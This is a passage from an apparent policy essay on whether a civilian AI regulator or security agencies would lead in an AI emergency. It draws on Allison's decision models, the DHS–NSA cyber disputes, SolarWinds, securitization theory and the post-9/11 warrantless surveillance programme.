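According to the bureaucratic-politics model, the lead goes to an official the president listens to. Anyone designing a regulator therefore faces a tradeoff, because the independence that protects an agency from political pressure may also exclude it from decisions in a crisis. Congress has often given the heads of regulators fixed terms to provide that protection, but a president may be least inclined to consult a head whom the previous president appointed.

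Often the same agency will have the skill, the routine and the access, and then all three models will seem correct. We learn more when these advantages are split among different agencies.

| Model | Who should lead | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The agency best suited to the leaders' goal | Officials compared the agencies' abilities before choosing | Leaders knowingly chose a less able agency |
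| Organisational routines | The agency with a procedure it can start at once | The response copies something the agency already did, including features that fit badly | The agency quickly invents a response unlike its usual work |
| Bureaucratic politics | The official the president trusts | The lead moves when that official leaves or loses favour | The same agency leads under presidents with different favourites |

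The ban of June 2026 looks partly like organisational routine, since the Commerce Department reused an export procedure that fitted badly. The Treasury secretary's prominence looks more like bureaucratic politics, since the Treasury has no general responsibility for AI. But officials feared for the banks, so a rational president might also have wanted him involved. Memos and calendars from the days before the decision would help distinguish between these explanations. Officials' memories are less useful, because most people later describe their choices as rational.

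### What agencies want and how they get their shape

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, developed the idea of organisational interests in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that career officials fight for their organisation's "essence", the work they think it exists to do, and neglect or resist tasks that distract from it. Air Force officers, for example, cared more about flying combat aircraft than about carrying the Army's troops. Officials also want money and good morale, but they may accept a smaller budget in return for more control over their operations.

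Halperin's argument suggests that security agencies will not necessarily try to take over everything to do with AI. The NSA's essence is espionage and network defence, so its officials have an obvious interest in early access to a model that finds software flaws. They have little reason to want the tedious job of hearing companies' appeals or checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The NSA might therefore take the part of AI closest to espionage and leave the rest. A large civilian regulator might survive but lose authority over the decisions that matter most in a crisis.

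In *Flawed by Design* (1999), the political scientist Amy Zegart asked why American security agencies so often seem badly built for their jobs. She studied the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA, which all get their legal basis from the National Security Act of 1947. The Army and President Truman wanted a unified military. The Navy feared losing its aircraft and its Marines and fought for a looser arrangement. The result was a Joint Chiefs committee in which each service could protect itself, and serious reform took until 1986. The CIA was a side issue in that fight, and the existing intelligence services largely succeeded in keeping it too weak to control them.

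Zegart thinks this happens more with security agencies than with domestic regulators. Industries and campaigners watch a regulator closely and press Congress about its design. Few voters or interest groups follow the structure of an intelligence agency, and secrecy makes that harder. Congress therefore leaves much of the fight over its design to the president and the existing bureaucracies, whose early compromises then last for decades.

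Her argument counts against the assumption that leaders can turn to an agency designed for the crisis at hand. It doesn't show that a civilian regulator would be any better. AI companies would lobby hard over its powers, and the Pentagon and the intelligence services would want their own systems exempted. The resulting regulator could have clear jurisdiction over ordinary products but very little over anything serious enough to alarm a president.

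### How much of this survives criticism

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner objected that Allison made the president look like one bargainer among many. A president chooses the heads of the main agencies, can dismiss them, and decides whose advice he hears. Robert Kennedy's post as attorney general gave him no claim to a say over missiles in Cuba, but he took part in the deliberations because his brother wanted him there. Krasner also worried about accountability. If voters come to believe that "the machine" makes policy, they have no reason to punish the politicians who run it.

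Robert McNamara's record is good evidence against the idea that officials' views follow their posts. He ran the Defense Department, yet at the start of the Cuban missile crisis he argued that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. In the 1966 and 1967 debates on Vietnam, he pressed for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives.

*Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022), a much larger test, supports Krasner on this point. It used computer-assisted and manual coding to analyse 5,400 texts from American deliberations during Cold War crises. Diplomats were as likely as Defense Department officials to recommend aggressive policies, but they said more about an adversary's politics, such as its leaders' resolve and public support, and expressed more uncertainty. Much of that additional uncertainty arose because political facts are usually harder to observe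 than tanks and missiles.

For AI policy, this finding suggests that including a civilian regulator in crisis discussions would probably give the president different information. It might not make the advice more moderate, since the regulator's head could be as hawkish as anyone. Intelligence officers would know what foreign hackers are attempting, while the regulator's staff would know how the model behaved in tests and how many hospitals depend on it. A president who hears only one of these accounts could easily misjudge the danger. Schub studied foreign crises, however, and nobody has run a comparable test on technology emergencies.

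Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond's more basic complaint, in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), was that Allison never made his assumptions clear enough to test. Both the organisational and the bureaucratic-politics models seem to involve many officials with limited knowledge and conflicting goals, so they are hard to tell apart. The bureaucratic-politics model includes so many influences, down to each official's personality, that Bendor and Hammond call it "an analytical kitchen sink". Their most pointed question is why a president would bargain with people he can fire. Sometimes he must, because an official has allies in Congress or knows things that he doesn't, but Allison did not work out when this would be true.

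Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison had been unfair to routines. A few simple rules can produce very complex behaviour, as chess shows, and organisations can be more reliable than the people in them. If *n* teams work independently on a problem and each has a probability *p* of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if three agencies test a model independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one notices it is about 94 per cent. The chance would be lower if they all used the same tests, but the calculation suggests that overlap between agencies can be worth paying for.

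Historians have corrected Allison's account of the crisis as well. He suspected that the Navy had followed its own routine and ignored Kennedy's order to move the blockade closer to Cuba. Joseph Bouchard's *Command in Crisis* (1991), which drew on naval records, describes a much more obedient Navy. Kennedy also ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He settled this on 27 October with a handful of advisers and kept it from the rest of the ExComm, which fits Krasner's view that a president decides how much each adviser may know.

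Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow revised the book version, *Essence of Decision*, in 1999, after transcripts of Kennedy's secret tapes became available. Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition still did not explain the crisis or fix the conceptual problems. The tapes do not settle the argument between the models. On 16 October, Kennedy regretted his earlier public warning to Moscow, saying, "Last month I should have said we don't care" (quoted in Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*). But having given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. His reasoning fits both a rational-actor account, in which he was concerned for the credibility of American threats, and a bureaucratic-politics account, in which he was a politician trapped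 by a statement he made before an election.

Lessons from the missile crisis of October 1962 may not apply widely. The military historian Eliot Cohen called the crisis unrepresentative and a poor guide for later leaders, in an essay that the United States Institute of Peace revisited some twenty years later. It was unusual for a president to give nearly all his time to one problem for two weeks.

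Allison's most durable point is about how decisions are carried out. Krasner found him more convincing on this than on how Kennedy made decisions, and accepted that a president short of time may have to choose from the options agencies already have. Who makes the decision depends more on the president's attention and on the people he trusts. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Jost 2025) likewise relates officials' influence to how centralised decisions are and how leaders choose their advisers. Jurisdiction and skill should therefore give a civilian regulator a good chance of being consulted and of running part of the response, but they are a much weaker reason to expect it to make the main decision.

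### Homeland Security and the NSA in 2009

American cybersecurity is a closer comparison with AI, because a civilian department had the mandate while an intelligence agency had most of the expertise. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 made the new Department of Homeland Security responsible for helping to protect critical infrastructure, including computer networks. A presidential directive the next year made the department the focal point for cybersecurity. In 2008 President Bush added a National Cyber Security Center within the department, directed by the technology entrepreneur Rod Beckstrom, to coordinate the government's cyber offices.

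Beckstrom resigned in March 2009, after about a year. In his resignation letter he wrote that the NSA "effectively controls" the Department of Homeland Security's cyber efforts through staff on loan and its technology. He also objected to a proposal to move his centre to an NSA site at Fort Meade, Maryland. He accepted that the NSA's work was important, but thought it dangerous for democracy to let one organisation handle all the government's network security and monitoring. He also considered intelligence culture very different from the culture of people who run and defend networks.

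The letter is one unhappy official's account. Beckstrom also complained that his centre had received only five weeks' worth of funding in a year, which he blamed on his own department and the White House budget office. A tiny office with so little money would have struggled even without the NSA's involvement.

Others openly preferred the NSA. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress a few weeks earlier that the NSA had the most cyber talent and that Homeland Security lacked the necessary skills. In April the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said his agency did not want to run cybersecurity for the whole government. This is roughly what Halperin would have expected, since the NSA could supply the technology and much of the knowledge without taking responsibility for every civilian department's computers.

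Homeland Security kept its legal mandate. The president and the White House set overall policy, and the department ran civilian defences with tools and warnings that came partly from the NSA. Much of the intelligence was classified, so outsiders could not easily contest the arrangement or judge whether it worked. In 2010 the Defense Department and Homeland Security formally agreed to place staff in each other's operations.

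The dispute does little to distinguish between Allison's models, because the NSA had the skill, the working systems and powerful supporters. It does show a gap in the premise that leaders choose the body with jurisdiction and skill, since no single body had both in 2009. The NSA's influence over civilian cryptography, which had a different legal basis, raised a similar problem.

### Assigning the roles before an incident

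President Obama tried to settle the roles in advance with Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in July 2016. It divided the federal response to a significant cyber incident into three main jobs. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, would investigate the attackers. Homeland Security would help victims repair their systems and find others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would coordinate intelligence. The NSA led none of these, although the Defense Department remained responsible for its own networks. The directive also provided for a temporary group to coordinate the agencies, without changing their legal powers.

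The SolarWinds hack tested this division. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the Treasury and Homeland Security itself. FireEye, a private security firm, uncovered the campaign in December 2020 after discovering that it had been hacked itself. Neither the civilian agencies nor the NSA had recognised what was going on.

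On the night of 13 December, CISA, which had taken over Homeland Security's role, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day. Within three days, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office had formed the coordinating group. A public statement in January described their jobs almost exactly as the directive had, with the NSA in a supporting role. So the agencies followed the plan, even though President Trump publicly played down the hack and had fired CISA's director weeks earlier.

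Coordination went less well. In February 2021 the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, called the response disjointed and asked for a clear leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, the new deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, was in charge. She had previously run the NSA's cybersecurity work. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that agencies had found sharing information slow and difficult. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the company's contracts stopped it from telling one agency that hackers had broken into another.

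CISA thus kept the repair work, while the White House took over the general direction, with President Biden announcing sanctions on Russia in April. Private companies had little to contest, since CISA's advice did not bind them. SolarWinds was also a fairly easy test of civilian control. The hackers had been spying for months but had not shut down hospitals or power stations, so officials had time to use the procedure and nobody had a strong reason to take the repair work away from CISA.

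The directive would have helped less in June 2026. It applies to events that harm computers or networks, or are about to. A report that someone can bypass a model's safeguards does not clearly qualify, because it can come before any attack.

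## Securitization and the return to ordinary politics

Whether a flaw in a model counts as an emergency depends partly on the flaw and partly on how officials describe it. Scholars of international relations study the effect of such descriptions as securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside the normal rules. Leicht uses the word for a transfer of control to the national security apparatus, but in the scholarly sense a health minister can securitize an issue without involving the military. The theory is mainly relevant to the last two premises of the case for a civilian regulator, which are that leaders do not bypass the regulator and that it keeps its civilian purpose.

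### How an issue becomes an emergency

The best-known version of the theory comes from Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues, known as the "Copenhagen School". In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action rather than describing one, like a promise. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

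Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the steps of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitizing actor, usually a politician or senior official, announces a threat to the survival of a "referent object", which is something people value, such as the state or the national culture. The actor asks for an extraordinary measure, perhaps secrecy or detention without trial, and an audience accepts or rejects the argument. Until the audience responds, the actor has made only a securitizing move. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quote the book's rule that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The issue can count as securitized even if the measure is never taken, as long as leaders could now justify it.

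Stritzel (2007) lists three conditions that help a securitizing move succeed: the claim follows the usual plot of a threat, a point of no return and a way out; the speaker has authority; and the threat resembles things people already fear. The head of an intelligence agency who warns that a model can break into banks would do well on all three.

None of this depends on how dangerous the issue really is. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and governments deal with them through speed limits, crash tests and recalls. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003, but President Bush persuaded most Americans that it did.

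The audience is the weakest part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain that the theory's inventors never explained which audience matters or how to tell when it has accepted a claim. They cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq, for which Tony Blair won Parliament's formal approval but not the public's moral support. They suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement allows the actor to proceed. In June 2026 that was a small group of senior officials, who settled the matter in private. But if a closed meeting counts as an audience, almost any government decision can pass for a successful securitization.

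Secrecy also makes an audience easier to persuade. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, argues that securitization meets resistance when people can compare official claims with their own experience. Millions of people use chatbots and can judge whether a warning about them sounds plausible, but hardly anyone could do that for a system inside a classified programme.

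The extraordinary measure may also be the removal of rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how politicians and AI companies use rivalry with China to argue against safety regulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race. Abiri's argument does not depend on the Copenhagen theory, but it implies that talk of national security might prevent a civilian regulator from being created, a danger that the regulator's advocates could easily overlook.

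### Security as routine work

Once people have accepted a threat for long enough, nobody has to argue that it is one. A standing body deals with it, and everyone takes that body's special powers for granted. Buzan and his co-authors called this institutionalised securitization and gave the example of the Netherlands, where the word "dikes" alone conveys urgency. Nuclear secrecy in the United States is another example. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official having to classify it. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, administered that rule for decades, which shows that civilians can run a permanent exception to the normal rules.

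Hansen, in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), points out that such arrangements are hard to undo because opponents have no new claim to contest. Secrecy makes this harder, because the public may have agreed to emergency treatment years ago and cannot see the classified information that would now change its mind.

The "Paris School", whose leading figure is the political sociologist Didier Bigo, puts much less weight on speeches. In its view, police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts carry out most securitization through everyday practice, such as deciding what goes into a database, whom to search and which cases belong together. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) agree with the Copenhagen School that threats are socially constructed, but think it concentrates too much on what politicians say. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction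 of Security*, similarly objects that the Copenhagen theory covers only the moment of intervention.

Bigo argues that these professionals also compete for missions, and that their competition has brought migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading. Security measures often need no emergency law. Tugba Basaran found that governments used ordinary legislation to create airport waiting zones, where officials hold people who have not legally entered the country. Thierry Balzacq found that linking the European Union's databases turned some officials into security professionals. Balzacq and colleagues add that when governments use soldiers against terrorism at home, the old division between police and military work does not simply return after the emergency.

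An AI regulator could change in this way without anyone bypassing it. Suppose it borrows staff from the NSA, requires security clearances for its best jobs and moves its most important tests onto classified computers. Each step might be sensible, and after five years its legal powers would be the same, but it might share results mainly with intelligence agencies and tell companies very little. Rod Beckstrom complained of something like this at Homeland Security in 2009.

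The Paris School's approach can define securitization too broadly. If any shared database or borrowed employee counts, the term covers most of modern government. A better test would be whether the practices changed the agency's decisions or who could see and challenge them.

### Four ways out of emergency treatment

Wæver developed the idea of desecuritization while thinking about Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to the state and then suppress it. West Germany pursued détente to reassure them, so that they would have fewer excuses to do this. In 1989 the claim that such contact threatened the state stopped working. Wæver calls this a speech-act failure, in which the regimes had lost confidence in themselves and nobody at the centre wanted to call for order.

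In one of Hansen's four forms of desecuritization, change through stabilisation, the conflict remains but the two sides recognise each other and gradually move some subjects into ordinary politics, as in détente. In another, replacement, a new threat takes the place of the old one. Turkey, for instance, stopped treating Syria and Iran mainly as security problems in the 2000s and began treating northern Iraq as one.

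Rearticulation removes the grievance itself. Denmark and its German neighbours fought two wars over their border region in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and later protections for the minorities on each side settled the dispute so thoroughly that the border is now hardly a political issue. Silencing hides the issue but leaves the people affected no better off. Megan MacKenzie found that officials in post-war Sierra Leone described female fighters as victims and camp followers. The officials still saw male fighters as a potential danger, so the men received money and help to return to civilian life that the women did not.

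A period of calm about AI could therefore have several causes. Officials might lift an emergency order because the developer had fixed the problem, or because a Chinese model had become the new worry. They might also have stopped collecting reports of the harm.

Hansen notes that nobody can desecuritize an issue by announcing that it is no longer a threat, since the announcement keeps people talking about threats. This gives routine administrative procedures an advantage over reassuring speeches. But technical administration can also take an issue out of politics. Hansen imagines an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS that would let health officials manage the disease as a technical matter. This might protect their funding from a hostile public debate, but it would also hide choices that voters have a right to argue about. An AI regulator that negotiated every dispute privately with developers would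 hide similar choices from voters.

### Whether securitization is always bad

Wæver generally advises "less security, more politics", but he accepts that responsible people must sometimes securitize an issue to prevent the worst. Claudia Aradau is more critical, objecting that securitization suspends democratic procedure and divides people into friends and enemies. She thinks critics should aim to emancipate the people it harms.

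In *Is Securitization a 'Negative' Concept?* (2012), Roe replied that emergency politics can still be scrutinized, since legislatures can examine and amend a measure even when they act fast. Rita Floyd would judge each case by its consequences. Both arguments seem right for AI. If a model could disable hospitals tomorrow, months of public consultation would be irresponsible. But Aradau's objection is strongest where officials act alone and in secret. The June ban had no public debate or expiry date, whereas even the hurried USA PATRIOT Act had a public debate and expiry dates for some provisions.

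### Humanity as the thing under threat

Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the term macrosecuritization for security claims above the scale of the nation, which group many smaller security issues under one overarching threat. In AI policy, the referent object, or the thing to be protected, is often humanity. For example, a widely signed 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy aimed mainly at the survival of humankind, to be achieved partly through mutual restraint among states.

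In 2023, Sears concluded that earlier attempts of this kind had failed because rivalry leads great powers to put national power first. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post, applies his argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner's influential 2024 essay about an AI race between the United States and China. The post argues that describing AI as a national contest makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate against shared dangers.

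The atomic bomb is the main precedent. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines why governments adopted and kept it. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, leading scientists called for international control after the war, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, governments had built their defence policies around the weapons. Politicians also had little reason to act in any particular year. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the risk would be about 4 per cent over a president's four-year term and about 63 per cent over a century.

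National self-interest can still produce measures that protect everyone. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that states gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the treaty banning such weapons. To protect its own citizens, a government might likewise require AI developers to limit their models' biological abilities, which would also benefit other countries. The paper also describes the opposite possibility, in which one state attacks another's data centres to stop it from winning the AI race.

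Appeals on behalf of humanity can both hurt and help a civilian regulator. No world government exists to act on them, so the response falls to national leaders, who may turn to their security agencies. But a regulator could probably share test results with foreign counterparts more easily than an intelligence agency could, which matters if every country faces the same danger.

### What a civilian body can contribute

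A civilian institution can be the audience that rejects a securitizing move. In August 2013 David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. The House voted no by 285 to 272, and he dropped the plan. A regulator could do the same only if the law required its consent or leaders chose to ask for it. Expertise alone would not be enough. In June 2026, for example, nobody needed CAISI's agreement to ban a model.

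A ready procedure may be more useful, because it lets leaders respond without extraordinary measures. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 under its ordinary powers over aircraft safety. President Trump announced the decision, but the agency carried it out. It later published the changes it wanted, took public comments and let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The agency had grounded the aircraft later than most foreign regulators, so having a procedure did not make it quick. The crashes involved no foreign enemy, which made it easier to leave the matter to civilians.

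Research on AI policy gives some support to the idea that institutions shape how governments understand a threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts, including government documents, scientists' statements and press articles. They adapted a distinction between three ways of presenting an issue:

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials describe | A direct danger to survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A manageable problem |
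| What they want | Defence | Resilience and better management | The best tradeoff with other goals |
| What they can justify | Secrecy and exceptional powers | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. Regulation accounted for 20.3 per cent of the coded passages and militarization for 1.6 per cent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, regulation accounted for 3.3 per cent and militarization for 10.7 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells infer that administrative bodies tend to turn exceptional threats into routine regulatory matters. That is plausible, but one would expect a national security commission to write about the military. They also acknowledge that most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's,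 so the president may matter more than the institution.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which terms occur close together. The most influential terms in the European network concerned product certification, such as "conformity assessment". Those in the American network named sectors such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, appeared near "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that each government turns the same alarm about AI into the kind of problem its institutions already handle.

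Their method shows what governments write, which can differ from what they do in a crisis. The American texts included Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. A reader would not have predicted the export directive of June 2026 from passages about risk management in schools and banks.

The third role of existing institutions is to take over an issue once it is no longer treated as an emergency. For much of the Cold War, American law treated encryption software as a weapon. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls on civilian goods, and in 2000 Commerce lifted most of the restrictions on ordinary products. This change owed a great deal to pressure from software companies. The existing civilian licensing office did not cause it but made it easier to carry out, and the security agencies could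 accept it more readily because they kept a say in licensing.

### A regulator that raises the alarm

A civilian regulator may have its own reasons to exaggerate. Wæver observed that security experts took a sudden interest in the environment, migration and drugs after 1989, when they needed new threats to remain relevant. An AI regulator with few powers might tell the legislature that AI could end human civilisation, and ask for authority to inspect every large data centre. The regulator may sincerely believe its warning, and the warning may be correct.

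Under the Copenhagen definition, the regulator is making a securitizing move. If AI was previously an ordinary policy issue, the regulator cannot be desecuritizing it, because there is no emergency to end. But if an intelligence agency already controls AI under secret orders, the regulator might use the same alarming language to win control and then replace the orders with published rules and appeals. Using that language would still be a securitizing move, but the eventual result could be desecuritization.

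The powers a regulator asks for matter more than the words it uses. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments can make developers report their training and test results without securitizing AI, because drug companies and aircraft makers already face similar duties. Having the government register, monitor and control every model above a certain level of ability would probably require securitization first. A regulator that talks about extinction is still working within normal politics if it accepts ordinary reporting powers and review by the courts. If it asks for secret orders with no right of appeal, it is trying to escape normal politics.

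The European Commission comes close to this case, since it both proposes laws and enforces some of them. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and Ackerl cite her remarks as evidence that the idea of catastrophic AI was already influencing policy. The EU's AI Act later gave the Commission powers over the most capable general-purpose models. But when she spoke, the legislation had been under negotiation for two years, and Parliament had backed rules for such models that June. Although von der Leyen had used the language of existential threat, the Commission gained its powers through normal lawmaking, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

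The strategy is still risky for a regulator. Richard Moss, whom Wæver quotes on environmental policy, warned that talk of security encourages centralised responses by powerful state organisations, even when such responses suit the problem badly. Many software flaws, for example, need fixes from thousands of companies. A regulator that has convinced the president that AI threatens the nation's survival will also find it hard to explain why the NSA should not take over the job.

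## Bypassing the surveillance court after 9/11

A president who believes that the nation's survival is at stake may also decide to bypass the institution that has legal authority over a matter. In a bypass, the executive acts without the institution but leaves it formally in place, and does so without relying on an emergency clause in the law. Unlike a legal change to the institution's powers, a bypass happens without a vote of the legislature, and the public may not hear of it.

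In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications inside the United States without the approval of the special court that Congress had created to rule on such surveillance. The case is a hard test of the premise that leaders do not bypass the competent body, because the court had clear jurisdiction, more than twenty years of experience and a procedure for emergencies. Although it was not a regulator, it could refuse permission, which is the power that matters most here.

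### What the law required

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators revealed that the FBI had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and that the NSA had collected copies of Americans' international telegrams for decades. The act generally required the government to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before tapping a line inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice chose the court's members, originally seven, from sitting federal judges. They met in secret and heard only the government's side.

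An application to the surveillance court had to describe the target and the facts that made officials think the target was a foreign power or its agent, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It also had to propose rules limiting the use of information about Americans. The judge then decided whether there was probable cause. Officials committed a crime if they deliberately carried out electronic surveillance that no statute authorized.

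A president hunting al-Qaeda had little reason to fear that the surveillance court would turn him down. By the end of 2000 it had approved about 13,000 applications and refused almost none. Critics called it a rubber stamp, while its defenders replied that Justice Department lawyers held back weak applications because they expected the judges to reject them. But the judges could be strict about accuracy, and they barred one FBI agent from appearing before them after the government admitted errors in about 75 applications.

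In an emergency, the attorney general could approve surveillance immediately but had to apply to the court within 24 hours. Congress extended this deadline to 72 hours in December 2001. After a declaration of war, the president could authorize surveillance without a court order for 15 days. The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that this period would give Congress time to consider any amendments the war required. They had therefore foreseen that the law might not suit a crisis, and they expected the president to ask Congress to change it.

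### The authorisation of October 2001

Three days after the attacks, the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, used his existing powers to target terrorists' foreign phone numbers on communications links with the United States. According to a draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog, Vice President Dick Cheney then asked, through the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, whether the NSA could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority, and Tenet asked what it could do with more. Nobody kept a record of these conversations. Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, drafted an authorisation with technical advice from Hayden, and Bush signed it on 4 October.

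The authorisation covered the contents of phone calls and internet messages, as well as their metadata, the records of who contacted whom. The NSA could collect contents if its own staff found probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism, a decision the law had given to a judge. It could collect metadata much more widely, for instance on any communication with at least one party outside the United States. Work began on 6 October. Within a week the NSA had cleared about 90 employees for the programme, and a supplier had sent it a shipment of servers meant for other customers. The servers travelled under police escort.

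The first authorisation lasted 30 days, but Bush renewed it, usually about every 45 days, for more than five years. The inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how the renewals worked. CIA analysts, who at first did not know what their work was for, wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. Tenet's chief of staff added a paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, stating that terrorists were able and determined to attack the country again. If the case for renewal looked weak, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more information. Intelligence staff called these documents "scary memos". No director refused to sign one. The threat was real, but nobody in this process had the job of arguing that the emergency was over. Around the time of the 2003 invasion, the administration also used the programme against Iraq's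 intelligence service.

The attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified the programme's legality on the day he first learned of it. Four weeks later, John Yoo, a deputy in the office that advises the executive on the law, wrote the first Justice Department opinion that directly addressed it. Yoo argued that the Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief, the power to gather intelligence needed to defend the country, and that Congress cannot restrict it. FISA would therefore be unconstitutional if it were the only lawful way to conduct such surveillance. Lawyers should read statutes to avoid that result, so he read FISA as a "safe harbor", an optional procedure for officials who wanted certainty. He also thought that preventing another attack made the searches reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

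His argument depended on the claim that Congress had not clearly said it meant to limit the president's wartime surveillance. But he never mentioned the 15-day clause, which is good evidence that Congress did mean to limit it. He also left out the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. In that case Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

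### The people who knew

Bush personally decided which officials, other than those who operated the programme, could learn of it. Until 2003 only three people at the Justice Department outside the FBI knew: Ashcroft, Yoo and the department's top intelligence lawyer, James Baker. Nobody told Baker at first. According to TheBlaze's *Classified report reveals how a government lawyer discovered a secret NSA surveillance* (2015), he became suspicious when he noticed "strange, unattributed" language in an ordinary surveillance application. Yoo's supervisor learned of Yoo's work on the programme from the press, after leaving office.

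The only judges on the court who knew about the programme were its presiding judges, Royce Lamberth from January 2002 and then his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. The White House told four members of Congress about it on 25 October 2001 and gave 17 briefings to legislators and staff before the programme became public. Hayden recalled that nobody at these briefings suggested stopping it. But the legislators could get little independent advice. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers.

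### The confrontation of March 2004

After Yoo left in 2003, two lawyers who took over the work, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, noticed the missing wartime clause and found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. They persuaded Ashcroft and his deputy, James Comey, that parts of the programme had no legal basis. On 4 March 2004, hours after agreeing with them, Ashcroft went into hospital with acute pancreatitis, and Comey took over his powers.

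The current authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. Cheney warned Comey that thousands of lives were at risk, but Comey would not approve a renewal. On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft explained his objections and said that Comey was now the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

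Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. In the new text, he asserted that his powers as commander in chief overrode FISA. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the programme, citing "the plain language of the FISA statute". On 12 March Comey and Mueller spoke to Bush separately, and Comey got the impression that Bush's staff had not told the president everything about the dispute. Five days later Bush agreed to change or stop the activities that the Justice Department could not defend.

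One of these was the bulk collection of internet metadata. According to the NSA inspector general's draft, quoted in emptywheel's *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), the department and the NSA immediately began trying to recreate the collection under a court order. Kollar-Kotelly granted the order in July.

The episode was a partial victory for the rule of law. The officials who threatened to resign did not insist on sending the whole programme to the court. In May, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion that found a new legal basis for intercepting international calls and messages in Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force against those responsible for the attacks. The interception continued without court orders for almost three more years.

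### Disclosure and the return to court orders

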